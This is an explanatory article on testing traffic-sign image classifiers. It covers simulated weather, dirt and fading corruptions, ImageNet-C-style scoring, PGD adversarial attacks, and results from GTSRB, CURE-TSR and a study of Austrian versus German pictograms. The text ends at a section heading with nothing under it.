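# Testing traffic-sign classifiers against weather, fading and dirt, and whether that robustness extends to adversarial attacks

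## Corruption tests, adversarial attacks and what transfer means

A traffic-sign classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that takes a small picture of one road sign and names its type, such as stop, yield or speed limit 60. A separate detector first finds the sign in the full camera frame and crops it out. The classifier scales this crop to a fixed size, computes a score for every type on its list and returns the highest-scoring type, even if mud or fog has made the sign unreadable.

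Driver-assistance systems and self-driving cars act on the labels that traffic-sign classifiers assign, so researchers test these classifiers on more than clean photographs. Some tests degrade the pictures the way weather, wear or a poor camera would. In others, an attacker searches for the change that most disrupts the classification. Training that helps with one kind of test may not help with the other, and measuring whether it does requires some care about how both tests work.

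The usual test bed is the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, or GTSRB. Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues cut its images from about ten hours of video, recorded on daytime drives in Germany in March, October and November 2010, as they describe in *Man vs. Computer* (2012). Each physical sign contributes 30 crops, spaced evenly over the car's approach, so the same sign appears small and coarse at a distance and large, often motion-blurred, up close. Each image contains one sign with a border of about 10% around it, and sizes range from 15×15 to 250×250 pixels, according to the Institut für Neuroinformatik, which hosts the data. There are 43 classes. *Robustness testing of AI systems* (Berghoff, Bielik and colleagues, 2021) counts 39,209 training images and 12,630 test images. A copy on Hugging Face has the same test images but only 26,640 for training, so two studies that both name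 GTSRB may have trained on different amounts of data.

In the benchmark's 2011 competition, a committee of convolutional networks got 99.46% of the test images right, compared with 98.84% for the average human and 99.22% for the best one. The committee made about 68 mistakes. Stallkamp and colleagues traced more than 15% of them to a single diamond-shaped right-of-way sign. The networks misread it in half of its pictures, where overexposure had washed out the yellow centre.

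The 99% figures cover only a narrow range of conditions, though. All images of one physical sign are on the same side of the split, which keeps near-duplicates out of the test set, but the training and test signs still come from the same drives, with the same type of camera, in daylight. The files also don't record the weather in each picture. GTSRB nevertheless remains the real-world standard, and *Synset Signset Germany* (2025) uses it to check how realistic its computer-generated sign images are.

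### Four places where an image degrades

Jöckel and Kläs built a tool that adds defects to GTSRB images at three levels: the object, its context and the sensor. The sensor level is worth dividing further. In *Tolerate Failures of the Visual Camera With Robust Image Classifiers*, Atif and colleagues split the camera into a lens and a body, which holds a colour filter, an image sensor and a signal processor. Together, these divisions give four places where an image can degrade: the sign's surface, the air between sign and car, the lens or windscreen, and the sensor and its software.

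Fading is a loss of colour and contrast in the sign itself, whatever the light or the camera. Dirt can be on the sign or on the lens, and studies differ in which they mean. Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023), in *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, add nine kinds of defect to GTSRB and treat dirt on the sign separately from dirt on the lens. The "dirty lens" condition in *Challenging Environments for Traffic Sign Detection* (2019) overlays pictures of soiled lenses and leaves the sign clean. Weather mostly acts in the air, as rain, falling snow or haze, but it can also leave drops, frost or steam on the lens, and wet snow can stick to the sign.

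A defect's effect on the classifier's input depends on whether it is on the sign, on the lens or in the air. Mud on a sign covers the same digit in every frame and looks larger as the car approaches. A smear on the lens stays in the same part of the frame while the sign moves, so a later frame may show the part of the sign that an earlier one hid. Haze reduces contrast across the whole image, including the background, and stretching the contrast of the crop should recover much of what was lost. Stretching helps much less with a faded sign in front of bright trees, because the trees already fill the brightness range.

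### The ImageNet-C recipe

The best-known design for a corruption test is ImageNet-C, which comes from general image classification. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced it in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, using software to corrupt the validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Sign researchers already had their own corruption set in *CURE-TSR* (2017), with twelve simulated conditions, but ImageNet-C supplied the scoring rules.

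The benchmark has 15 main corruptions in four groups: noise (Gaussian, shot and impulse), blur (defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom), weather (snow, frost, fog and brightness) and digital (contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression). Each has five severity levels, which gives 75 damaged versions of the validation set. Where possible, the damage varies between images, so each foggy image has a different fog pattern. Researchers may tune a method on four extra corruptions (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation) and keep the main 15 for the final test.

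That separation serves the benchmark's main rule, which is not to train on the test corruptions. The preprint, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2018), rules out training on any of the 75. The published version only discourages the practice and asks anyone who does it to say so.

A high score for a sign classifier on simulated snow means little if the same snow program produced its training images. Mu and Gilmer (2019), in *MNIST-C*, built a similar set of 15 corruptions for handwritten digits, picked from 31 candidates. A network trained only on clean digits averaged 91.21% accuracy on the 15. Further training on only the corruption to be tested raised that average to 99.15%. But when they trained it on all the candidates except the one being tested, average accuracy on the held-out corruption rose only from 90.4%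 to 91.7%. On one corruption, an inverted stripe down the middle of the image, accuracy fell from 91.47% to 75.36%.

In the scoring for one corruption, E₁ to E₅ are the model's error rates at the five severities, and E₀ is its error rate on clean images. R₁ to R₅ and R₀ are the same quantities for a reference model, which in ImageNet-C is AlexNet, an early convolutional network.

Corruption error: CE = (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅) ÷ (R₁ + R₂ + R₃ + R₄ + R₅)

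Relative corruption error: relative CE = (E₁ + … + E₅ − 5E₀) ÷ (R₁ + … + R₅ − 5R₀)

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of CE over the 15 corruptions, and relative mCE is the average of relative CE. Dividing by the reference adjusts for how hard each corruption is, since fog hides an object more than a change in brightness does. CE compares how often two models fail on damaged images, while relative CE subtracts each model's clean error first, so it compares how much their error rises when the images are damaged.

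This example uses only two corruptions, and all the numbers are illustrative. The model has a clean error of 1%, and the reference has 5%.

| Corruption | Model's errors at severities 1–5 (%) | Reference's errors (%) | CE | Relative CE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 2, 4, 8, 14, 22 (sum 50) | 10, 15, 20, 25, 30 (sum 100) | 50 ÷ 100 = 50% | 45 ÷ 75 = 60% |
| Contrast | 3, 7, 14, 26, 40 (sum 90) | 8, 12, 18, 26, 36 (sum 100) | 90 ÷ 100 = 90% | 85 ÷ 75 = 113% |

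The mCE is 70% and the relative mCE is about 87%. Under the contrast corruption, the model makes fewer errors than the reference, but its error rate rises more from its clean-image level than the reference's does.

Real networks show the same split. ResNet-50, a later network, has a clean ImageNet error of 23.9%, compared with AlexNet's 43.5%. Its mCE is 76.7%, which looks like solid progress, but its relative mCE is 105.0%. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness itself had barely changed and that most of the mCE gain came from better clean accuracy.

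This distinction matters less on GTSRB, because subtracting the clean errors hardly changes the result if both the model and the reference have clean errors near 1%. The choice of reference matters more there. ImageNet-C's rules allow any baseline, so mCE figures from two sign studies are comparable only if both studies divided by the same model's errors on the same images. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues), a public ranking of robust image classifiers, uses no reference and reports accuracy averaged over corruptions and severities.

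The average gives every corruption and severity equal weight, although some are more common on real roads than others. Groß and colleagues instead drew their test conditions from 2.7 million settings generated from German weather records and street locations, so common conditions count for more. Their average comes closer to an expected failure rate for a car in Germany. The equal-weight average is better for finding out which conditions impair the classifier, including rare ones.

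How well do the ImageNet-C corruptions stand in for what happens to a road sign? A rough matching looks like this.

| Where the image degrades | On the road | Nearest ImageNet-C corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Sign surface | Fading, dirt, stickers, stuck snow | Contrast and saturation for fading, spatter for dirt |
| Air | Rain, falling snow, haze, darkness | Snow, fog, brightness |
| Lens or windscreen | Drops, mud, frost, steam | Spatter, frost, frosted-glass blur, defocus blur |
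| Sensor and software | Noise, camera shake, compression | The three noises, motion blur, pixelation, JPEG |

The top row is the weakest. Spatter imitates rain or mud on a lens, so its splashes can land anywhere in the picture, not just on the sign. Contrast and saturation, the stand-ins for fading, change the background as well as the sign. Spatter and saturation are also among the four extra corruptions that the standard mCE leaves out, so a published ImageNet-C score includes only contrast as an approximation of fading and nothing close to dirt. Yet both raise AlexNet's average error well above its 43.5% on clean images, to 71.8% under spatter and 65.8% under saturation, compared with 85.3% under contrast.

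Image size also makes corruption results hard to compare. In their preprint, Hendrycks and Dietterich warned that results on corrupted 32×32 images did not predict robustness on larger ones. Sign classifiers often work at close to 32×32. One leading entry in the GTSRB competition scaled its inputs to that size and the winning committee used 48×48, while Berghoff and colleagues tested one network at 32×32 and another at 299×299. A blur three pixels wide spans about a tenth of the width of a 32-pixel image and a hundredth of the width of a 299-pixel one. Severity 3 can therefore mean very different amounts of damage in different studies, and it also matters whether the program corrupts the image before or after scaling. The warning came from photographs of objects, and signs may behave differently because their shapes are simple. It is still a reason to be careful about applying ImageNet-C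 results to GTSRB.

### Attacks within a budget

None of these corruptions depends on the model. Fog does not look for the pixels where a particular network is weak. An adversarial perturbation does exactly that, and Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the definition that most later work uses. Let x be an image, y its correct label and L the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The attacker looks for the change δ that solves

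maximise L(x + δ, y) over all δ in the allowed set.

The budget is the set of changes an attacker is allowed to make to an image. The most common type, the L∞ budget, allows each pixel value to change by at most ε. Images usually store the brightness of each colour as a whole number from 0 to 255, so with ε = 8/255 the attacker can change a value of 100 to anything from 92 to 108. Croce and colleagues use 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32×32 photographs, and 4/255 for ImageNet. Researchers choose these limits so that a human viewer would still give the image the same correct label. Other budgets limit the total size of the change (the L₂ norm) or the number of pixels changed (L₀).

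Nobody can solve the maximisation exactly for a large network, so attackers approximate it. The standard method is projected gradient descent, PGD:

1. Start from the image plus a small random change within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. It tells, for every pixel value, whether raising it or lowering it makes the model's answer worse.
3. Move every pixel value by a small fixed step in the harmful direction.
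4. Wherever a value has strayed further than ε from the original, put it back at the limit.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, often for ten to fifty rounds, and if need be start again from another random point.

With a budget of 8 and a step of 2, a pixel value that starts at 100 and increases at each step goes to 102, 104, 106 and 108. The next step would take it to 110, so the fourth instruction returns it to 108. An older attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step of full size ε.

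Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of five example images from two standard datasets. The runs ended at different perturbed images with very similar losses, which they took as evidence that no gradient-based attack would do much better. They then used PGD in a defence called adversarial training, which replaces the images at each training step with PGD versions made against the current model and trains the model to classify those. On CIFAR-10, their network kept 46% accuracy against the strongest attacks they tested.

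Accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on a model's robust accuracy, because a better attack may succeed where the tested ones failed. Croce and colleagues report a defended model that kept 18.50% accuracy under AutoAttack, their standard set of four attacks. When they ran one of the four from 30 random starting points instead of a single one, accuracy fell to 7.40%. Corruption tests don't have this problem, because the damaged images are fixed and anyone can count the errors.

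### Average error and worst-case error

Corruption tests and attack tests count failures differently. A corruption test measures the model's average error rate over many pictures and many kinds of damage. An attack test counts a picture as a failure if any change within the perturbation budget makes the model misclassify it.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a program makes 1,000 noisy copies of a stop sign and the classifier misreads ten of them. Its average error on that sign is 1%, but its worst-case error is 100% because an attacker needs only one of the ten. Training on random noise might cut the failures from ten to two. That would be a real fivefold improvement on the road, but an attacker could still use either of the remaining two.

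Worst-case counting can be applied to ordinary image changes as well as tiny pixel changes. Berghoff and colleagues use it for changes such as rotation, where an image counts as robust only if the network labels it correctly at every angle in the permitted range. The kind of change can therefore vary separately from whether the test averages over it or searches it for the worst case. A study that compares average accuracy in fog with worst-case accuracy under PGD varies both at once.

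Worst-case protection within a budget also does not imply average-case protection against changes outside it. Dense fog or a patch of mud can change pixel values by 100 or more out of 255, so a guarantee for every change up to 8/255 does not cover them. A network with that guarantee might still handle them better if it has come to rely on sturdier features of the sign, but this can only be established by experiment.

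### Two meanings of transfer

The literature uses "transfer" in two senses. In attack transfer, an adversarial image made to fool one model also fools another. An attacker without access to a car's classifier can therefore make the perturbation against a substitute model, and it often fools the real one too. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (2018) proves, under assumptions about how the data are generated, that two sufficiently accurate classifiers must share some adversarial perturbations.

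Robustness transfer occurs when a model's robustness to one type of perturbation carries over to another. Unlike attack transfer, it helps the defender. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) studied when it happens in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*. For a sign classifier, the question is whether training on snow and dirt makes PGD less effective.

Adversarial images made against an ordinary classifier are not a reliable test of a corruption-trained one. If the corruption-trained classifier reads most of them correctly, that may mean only that the attack transferred badly. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network kept 64% accuracy against transferred attacks and 46% against direct ones. To measure the corruption-trained model's adversarial robustness, the attacker has to use that model's own gradients.

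### A test for robustness transfer

A controlled test of corruption training compares two classifiers that differ only in whether they received it. One is trained on ordinary sign images and the other on the same images with simulated corruptions added. Both use the same architecture, input size and ordinary augmentation such as cropping. They also need the same number of training steps, because adding corrupted copies to a dataset otherwise means more training. Each model is then attacked directly, with the same method and budgets. The test should include several pairs trained from different random starts, since two runs of the same recipe also differ a little. Running corruptions and gradient attacks on the same models, as the traffic-sign benchmark VISAT does, shows whether the two scores rise and fall together, but a gain can be credited to corruption training only if the models differ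 in nothing else.

An attack that is too weak or too strong can hide a difference in robustness between corruption-trained and plain models. For example, the two models might score 97% and 96% at a budget of 0.5/255, 61% and 42% at 2/255, and 0% each at 8/255. Testing at the middle budget would show a gain of 19 points. A study that tested only at 8/255 would report no transfer, and one that tested only at 0.5/255 would find a gain of just one point.

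Kang and colleagues developed a rule for choosing attack budgets, using 32 attacks of five types on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The weakest budget should be mild enough that a model trained against it is about as accurate as one trained on untouched images. The strongest should cut accuracy substantially even after adversarial training, or alter the images enough to confuse people. They recommend testing a whole range between the two. In their results, training against strong elastic distortions, which bend the image locally, made models more resistant to those distortions but less resistant to every other type of attack. Testing at a single budget would not have revealed this. They gave most attacks 50 steps in evaluation, compared with 10 in training, to make sure that PGD had converged.

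It also takes little extra work to test the model with an attack that uses no gradients. PGD needs useful gradients, and some training methods make the gradients useless without making the model any harder to fool. If the gradient-free attack fools the model more often than PGD does, the PGD result overstates the model's robustness.

Transfer can also be tested in the other direction, by training one model adversarially and an otherwise identical model normally, then scoring both on corruptions that neither has seen. Severity levels then replace attack budgets. At severity 1, two good sign classifiers may both lose almost no accuracy, and at severity 5, too little of the sign may be left for either to read. Reporting only the average over all five levels can therefore hide a difference at the middle levels.

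## CURE-TSR and its twelve simulated conditions

In December 2017, the year before Hendrycks and Dietterich posted their preprint, Dogancan Temel and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology presented *CURE-TSR* (Challenging Unreal and Real Environments for Traffic Sign Recognition). Like ImageNet-C, it has five severity levels for each condition, but it has no reference model or mCE. The group applied the conditions to whole road scenes before cropping out the signs, which explains several of the odder results.

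### From Belgian streets to two million crops

The real half of the dataset comes from BelgiumTS, an earlier dataset recorded in Belgium by a van with eight roof cameras that took a picture every metre. Temel's group chose the camera with the clearest driver's view and divided its footage into 49 videos of 300 frames. They labelled 14 types of sign, including stop, yield, no entry and no parking, wherever at least half of the sign was visible. All speed limits share one label, so a classifier trained on these images doesn't have to distinguish 60 from 80, unlike one trained on GTSRB.

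The simulated half comes from Unreal Engine 4, a program for making video games. The group built a virtual city with streets, lamps and signs, then sent a car with a camera along a set route to record another 49 videos. The engine stores the position of every object, so nobody had to label these signs by hand.

The group then ran the videos through Adobe After Effects, a film-effects program, once for each condition and level, and cropped the signs from the results. The group did not add haze to the simulated videos, so those have eleven conditions. The uncropped videos form a companion dataset for sign detection, *CURE-TSD*, with 5,733 sequences and about 1.72 million frames.

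CURE-TSR has 2,206,106 crops, compared with about 52,000 images in GTSRB. According to the group's *CURE-TSR* poster, only 38,446 of the CURE-TSR crops are undamaged originals, 10,626 real and 27,820 simulated. The rest are processed copies of these originals. Many of the real originals also show the same physical sign from a metre nearer or farther away, so the dataset has far fewer than two million different signs and scenes.

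### How After Effects produces the damage

The group had first proposed only blur, exposure, rain and snow as conditions for a student competition. Members of an IEEE technical committee recommended most of the other conditions. *Traffic Sign Detection under Challenging Conditions* (Temel, Chen and AlRegib, 2019) gives the filter settings for the real videos.

| Condition | Effect | What changes with the level |
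|---|---|---|
| Decolorization | Black-and-white filter | Number of filter layers |
| Lens blur | Camera blur with a hexagonal iris | Radius 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 |
| Gaussian blur | Even blur in all directions | Blurriness 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 |
| Codec error | Time displacement, which shifts parts of the picture | Maximum displacement 0.1 to 0.5 |
| Darkening | Lower exposure | −1, −3, −5, −7, −9 |
| Overexposure | Higher exposure | 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 |
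| Dirty lens | Overlay of dusty-lens images | Number of overlays |
| Noise | Random pixel noise | 20, 40, 60, 70, 71 |
| Rain | Bluish tint and falling drops | 10,000 to 100,000 drops |
| Snow | White glow and falling flakes | 10,000 to 140,000 flakes |
| Shadow | Dark vertical stripes | Opacity 15, 30, 45, 60, 75% |
| Haze | Grey gradient and grey layer, with some blur | Layer opacity 10, 20, 30, 40, 50% |

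Decolorization converts each hue to grey, with brightness set to 40 for red, 60 for yellow and 20 for blue. The red disc of a no-entry sign therefore turns dark grey, while its white bar stays white.

To simulate haze, the group placed a light grey ellipse over the farthest visible point of the road, opaque at its centre and transparent at its edge, and moved it by hand as the car advanced. This makes distant objects fade first, as they do in real haze. They also blurred the picture slightly, lowered its exposure, brightness and contrast, and covered the whole frame with an even grey layer. At 50% opacity, that layer alone moves every pixel halfway towards a brightness of 206 out of 255. A dark digit goes from 20 to 113 and its pale background from 230 to 218, so the difference between them halves from 210 to 105.

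To simulate rain, the group laid a blue gradient over the scene and generated falling drops. For snow, they added a white horizontal glow and generated flakes, and they simulated a camera outside the car, with no windscreen in front of it.

Temel and colleagues set the levels by eye, aiming for a level 1 that leaves every sign as visible as before and a level 5 that makes small, distant signs nearly impossible to see. The levels are therefore not evenly spaced, and they don't match across conditions. For example, levels 4 and 5 of the noise condition are set at 70 and 71, which makes them almost the same test.

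Each severity level also describes the full frame, not the cropped sign. The real signs range from 10×11 to 206×277 pixels, and all signs in a frame get the same blur, so crops with the same severity label can be lightly or heavily damaged.

### The 2017 baselines

In the first experiment, the group trained seven simple classifiers on 7,292 clean real images and tested them on 3,334 images at each level of each condition, for a total of 200,040 damaged images. Six of the classifiers combined greyscale pixels, colour pixels or HoG features with one of two standard methods, a softmax classifier or a support vector machine. HoG (histograms of oriented gradients) features summarise the directions of edges in each part of the image. The seventh classifier was a small convolutional network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers.

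Codec errors reduced accuracy the most, by at least 30% for every classifier at level 1 and at least 46% at level 5. Severe lens blur, Gaussian blur and overexposure each reduced every classifier's accuracy by at least 27%. Severe decolorization reduced the accuracy of the colour-based and HoG-based classifiers by at least 10%, while even severe darkening reduced accuracy by no more than a few percent.

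The paper does not specify whether these percentages are points of accuracy or shares of the clean accuracy. If a classifier had a clean accuracy of 90%, a loss of 46% would leave 44% if measured in points and about 49% if measured as a share. This ambiguity doesn't change the order of the conditions, but it is a reason not to compare these figures with exact accuracies from other studies.

The codec result is partly due to the cropping. Time displacement can move a piece of the sign to another part of the frame, while the crop stays at the original coordinates. The classifier may then receive only part of the sign, or none of it. This explains how a level meant to leave signs fully visible in the scene could reduce performance by at least 30%.

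Overexposure destroys much more information than darkening. The group normalised each image before classification by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. A darkened image keeps its pattern of lighter and darker areas but with less contrast, which normalisation restores. In an overexposed image, the bright areas all reach the maximum value, so rescaling cannot separate them. The washed-out right-of-way sign that misled the winning committee on GTSRB was a naturally occurring example of this problem.

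Normalisation should also help against an even layer of haze. The pixel-based classifiers and the small network did stay fairly steady in haze, while the HoG-based classifiers became less accurate with each level. But in *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning* (2020), a network scored only 55.2% at level 3 and 47.5% at level 5, even though it had been trained on both clean images and level-2 haze. Different training images or preprocessing may explain the difference, in which case the 2017 haze result is specific to its setup.

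The sizes of these baselines' losses are a poor guide to how much performance a current classifier would lose. A network with two convolutional layers was small even in 2017, and the other six classifiers used methods that deep networks had already overtaken on GTSRB. However, the causes of the losses, such as saturated highlights and displaced pieces, are in the images and would affect any model.

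### Dirt that misses the sign, and colour loss that isn't fading

More dirt on the lens did not always lower accuracy. The group raised the dirt level by laying more dirt images over the whole 1,628×1,236-pixel frame. Even the largest real sign covers less than 3% of that area, and most signs cover far less. A new smear can easily land on the road or the sky, leaving the level-5 crop looking just like the level-4 crop. The average over all crops therefore mixes signs behind thick dirt with clean ones, so a flat accuracy curve does not prove that the classifier can recognize signs through dirt. A stricter test would measure how much of each sign the dirt covers and sort the crops by that share.

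Decolorization, which seems the closest match to fading, has a different weakness. It removes colour but leaves most of the contrast in brightness. The group's greyscale classifiers, which use no colour information, performed about equally well at every level, so the filter must have left that contrast largely intact.

Prabhushankar, Kwon and colleagues (2018), in *Semantically Interpretable and Controllable Filter Sets*, reached the same conclusion by a different method. They trained an unsupervised network on small patches of ImageNet photographs and sorted its learned filters into colour and edge filters. They then trained a sign classifier on the edge filters' responses alone. Its accuracy stayed high and steady across all five levels of decolorization, while the classifiers that used colour got worse.

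Real signs often fade unevenly because some colours bleach before others. A red rim that has faded to pale pink loses much of its brightness contrast with the white field inside it, whereas the After Effects filter keeps the rim dark. A classifier that relies on edges would do well under decolorization but might fail on the bleached sign, where the edge is weaker.

### Corrupted copies and simulator images

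In a second experiment, the group repeated the test with images added to the training set. They tried flipped signs, corrupted copies of real signs and corrupted signs from the simulator.

Flipping the clean images lowered average accuracy by 6.78%. The *no parking* sign has one diagonal bar and the *no stopping* sign has two that cross. A model trained on the single bar in both directions learns something close to a cross and confuses the two signs more often.

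The group added corrupted copies of the 20 largest training images of each sign type, under eleven conditions. This gave 20 × 11 × 14 = 3,080 extra images, so each original must have been used at only one severity level per condition. Average accuracy fell by 0.45%. The group also tested 3,080 simulator images, which came from 220 different originals per sign type instead of 20. With these, accuracy rose in 73 of the 84 combinations of classifier and condition in the results table, although the text gives 72. Averaged over conditions, the gains ranged from 0.20% for one HoG-based classifier to 2.92% for one greyscale classifier.

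The authors explained the first result by noting that the training set already contained the original images from which the corrupted copies were made. That can't be the whole reason, because corruption training usually means adding corrupted copies of the training images, and it often works. Mu and Gilmer's digit classifier improved greatly when they trained it on the corruption to be tested. On CURE-TSR, Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *From Snow to Rain*, gave every clean training image a corrupted counterpart, and accuracy in the heaviest snow rose from below 70% to about 76%.

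*Model-Based Robust Deep Learning* contains a second counterexample. A network trained on clean images and the dataset's level-2 snow images scored 60.9% on level-5 snow. Another network scored 70.7% after training on the same clean images and snowy versions of them made by a generative model, with the hardest of several versions chosen at each step. Both networks trained on the clean images, so the 9.8-point gap must come from how the researchers made and chose the snowy images.

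A more likely explanation is that the 2017 copies were too few and too similar. The training set averaged about 520 clean images per sign type, and only 20 of each type had corrupted versions. Those 20 were the largest crops, which come from the last few metres before the van passed a sign, so many of them may show the same sign from almost the same angle. Small and distant signs, which suffer most from blur and haze, had no corrupted examples. The 0.45% loss is also small enough that retraining from another random start might reverse it, and the paper reports no repeated runs.

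The simulator images did better than the copies, but they also had more originals, new angles, new lighting and a different source. To separate these effects, the group would have needed at least two more training sets. One would contain corrupted versions of 220 different real images per sign type, or as many as the footage contains. The other would contain the same simulator images without corruption. If the clean simulator images had helped just as much, the gain would have come from the additional sign images rather than the simulated weather.

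The haze results suggest that the gains came at least partly from training on more varied signs. The simulator images contained no haze, yet accuracy in haze rose by 2.22% on average, about as much as in snow (2.35%) and dirty lens (2.29%), which they did contain. The researchers attributed the haze gain to its resemblance to blur and overexposure. The gains for the two types of blur (3.02% and 3.97%) fit that explanation, but overexposure doesn't fit well, because training on overexposed simulator images raised accuracy on overexposed real ones by only 0.75%. A general benefit from more varied signs would explain the similar gains across most conditions more simply. The change in accuracy on clean images would have helped to settle this, but the researchers did not report it.

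### The detection videos and the 2017 competition

Before the CURE-TSR paper appeared, the full-frame videos were first used publicly in the 2017 Video and Image Processing Cup, a student competition of the IEEE Signal Processing Society. *Traffic Signs in the Wild* (Temel and AlRegib, 2018) describes the competition. Teams received 3,978 videos for development in March and submitted their programs in July, and the organisers tested the programs on 1,755 other videos. Nineteen teams from ten countries registered, and three presented at the final in Beijing in September.

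The development videos contained every condition used in the test. ImageNet-C's rules discourage this overlap, but the teams built their systems around it. The winners, three undergraduates from the Bangladesh University of Engineering and Technology who called themselves Neurons, trained a network to recognise a video's condition. Their program then chose a repair, such as stretching the contrast for haze or removing streaks for rain, before one network located the signs and another named them.

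Precision is the share of a program's detections that are correct, and recall is the share of all signs that it finds. Neurons won with a precision of 0.550 and a recall of 0.320, so the best entry missed about two thirds of the signs. In *Challenging Environments for Traffic Sign Detection*, Temel, Alshawi and colleagues analysed the four best programs and found that severe conditions reduced precision by 0.17 and recall by 0.28 on average.

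In the same study, the rank correlation between results on the real and the simulated videos, averaged over conditions, was 0.915 for recall and 0.781 for precision. This is good evidence that a virtual city can replace real streets in this kind of test. Both sets of videos went through the same After Effects filters, so the comparison doesn't show whether the simulated weather resembles real weather.

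Temel and colleagues then analyzed only the real videos, which they called CURE-TSD-Real, and concluded that a dirty lens cuts detection performance by about half. That figure is an average of very different results. Neurons' program lost between 72% and 87%, depending on the measure, while the program from the runner-up, PolyUTS, lost 7% or 8%.

| Program | Precision, clean | Precision, dirty lens | Recall, clean | Recall, dirty lens |
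|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.04 |
| PolyUTS | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

PolyUTS looks robust mainly because it detected only 7% of signs to begin with, the ones easiest to see, so its recall could not fall much. Neurons' recall dropped to 0.00 in rain, haze and decolorization, despite the repair steps.

These numbers can't be compared directly with the classification accuracies from CURE-TSR. The classifiers only had to choose among 14 sign types for an image already cropped to the sign, while the competition programs also had to draw a box around each sign in a frame of two million pixels, and could report signs that weren't there. The losses on the real videos are also relative, so a fall in recall from 0.18 to 0.05 counts as a loss of about 72%, although the difference is only 13 percentage points.

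Even the two detection studies use different rules for a correct detection. One divides the overlap between the predicted and true boxes by the area of the smaller box, and the other divides it by the total area the two boxes cover. Both require a score of at least about 50%. A predicted box that contains the whole sign but is twice as wide and twice as high scores 100% under the first rule and 25% under the second, so it would count as correct only in the first study.

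Dirt also affects classification and detection differently. A classifier that receives only the cropped sign is unaffected by a smear in the corner of the frame. A detector searches the whole frame, so it may mistake the smear for a sign or miss a real sign nearby because the smear reduces contrast.

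## German signs under average corruption and worst-case search

Temel's group chose all the image corruptions in CURE-TSR before testing any classifier, then measured average accuracy on the corrupted images. Other researchers have tested classifiers on German signs in much the same way. Berghoff and colleagues instead searched for a change to each image that would make the classifier fail.

### Austrian and German pictograms

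The pictogram is the drawing on a sign, and countries draw the same rule differently. Maletzky, Thumfart and Wruß (2021), in *Comparing the Machine Readability of Traffic Sign Pictograms in Austria and Germany*, tested whether this matters to a neural network. They compared the current Austrian pictograms, the current German ones and a new set that a designer had proposed to make Austrian signs easier for people to read. They couldn't use GTSRB or any other set of photographs, because the new signs weren't on the roads yet, so they made their own images:

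1. They cut 14 signs out of photographs of Austrian motorways, seven round and seven triangular, and added a mirror image of each.
2. They replaced the pictograms with those of 18 prohibitions and 6 warnings, matching the colours and perspective of the photograph. This gave 336 clean images per design.
3. They applied one of ten corruptions, chosen at random, to each copy of a clean image. The ten include Gaussian noise, blur and rain.
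4. They shrank the result and enlarged it again to 64×64 pixels, which removes detail as distance would.

Each clean image produced 250 corrupted ones, 50 at each of five intensities. The intensity controls only how much the image shrinks in the last step. Rain at level 5 is therefore no heavier than rain at level 1, and the accuracy curve mostly measures how well the networks classify low-resolution images. All three designs received the same corruptions, down to the individual streaks of rain, so any difference in accuracy comes from the designs or from chance in training.

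The table gives accuracy in per cent for the better of two architectures, a network by Li and Wang that had reached 99.66% on GTSRB. Maletzky and colleagues trained and tested a separate model at each intensity for the numbered columns, and trained one model on all five intensities for the last column. Every figure is an average of three runs.

| Trained on | Tested on | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | All |
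|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austrian | Austrian | 99.58 | 99.40 | 98.04 | 97.61 | 94.75 | 98.89 |
| German | German | 99.72 | 99.38 | 98.78 | 97.13 | 94.86 | 98.85 |
| New Austrian | New Austrian | 99.60 | 99.53 | 98.92 | 96.96 | 94.56 | 98.68 |
| Austrian | German | 80.24 | 81.46 | 81.31 | 80.63 | 75.11 | 83.94 |
| German | Austrian | 81.63 | 82.90 | 82.83 | 79.46 | 74.51 | 82.03 |

The choice of design hardly matters when the model has trained on it. The three designs are within 0.21 points of each other in the last column. A statistical test found no significant difference, but with three runs per design it could easily have missed a small one.

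The Austrian-trained model loses 19 points at level 1 when switched to German signs, whose design is unfamiliar to it, but less than 5 when going from level 1 to level 5 on Austrian signs. A few signs cause much of the loss from unfamiliar designs. The German-trained model recognised only 1.13% of the Austrian signs that ban trucks with trailers, and often mistook them for the sign that bans all trucks. The German pictogram shows the whole truck, while the Austrian one shows only a small part of it. Heatmaps of the pixels that most influenced the answer suggest that the networks relied on the front of the truck, but Maletzky and colleagues warn that such maps can't prove why a model failed.

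Training a model on more sign designs mainly improves its scores on those designs. A model trained on both current sets scored 98.69% on them and 85.48% on the new Austrian set. After training on all three sets, the model scored at least 98.3% on each.

The study provides less evidence about corruption training because every training image was corrupted, so there is no clean-trained model for comparison. It only compares training on a narrow range of intensities with training on a wide one. The five separate Austrian models averaged 97.88%, while the single model trained on all intensities scored 98.89%, nearly halving the error rate. Maletzky and colleagues think the sharper training images helped the model classify the coarser ones. But the single model also had five times as many training images as each separate model, which may explain part of the gain.

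The wider range helped little with foreign signs. Compared with the average of the five separate models, accuracy rose from 79.75% to 83.94% for Austrian-trained models on German signs, and from 80.27% to 82.03% for German-trained models on Austrian signs. Most of the gap remained. Training with rain, noise and coarse pixels did not enable the networks to recognise a truck drawn differently, though people do this easily.

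### Seven corrupted copies of the GTSRB test set

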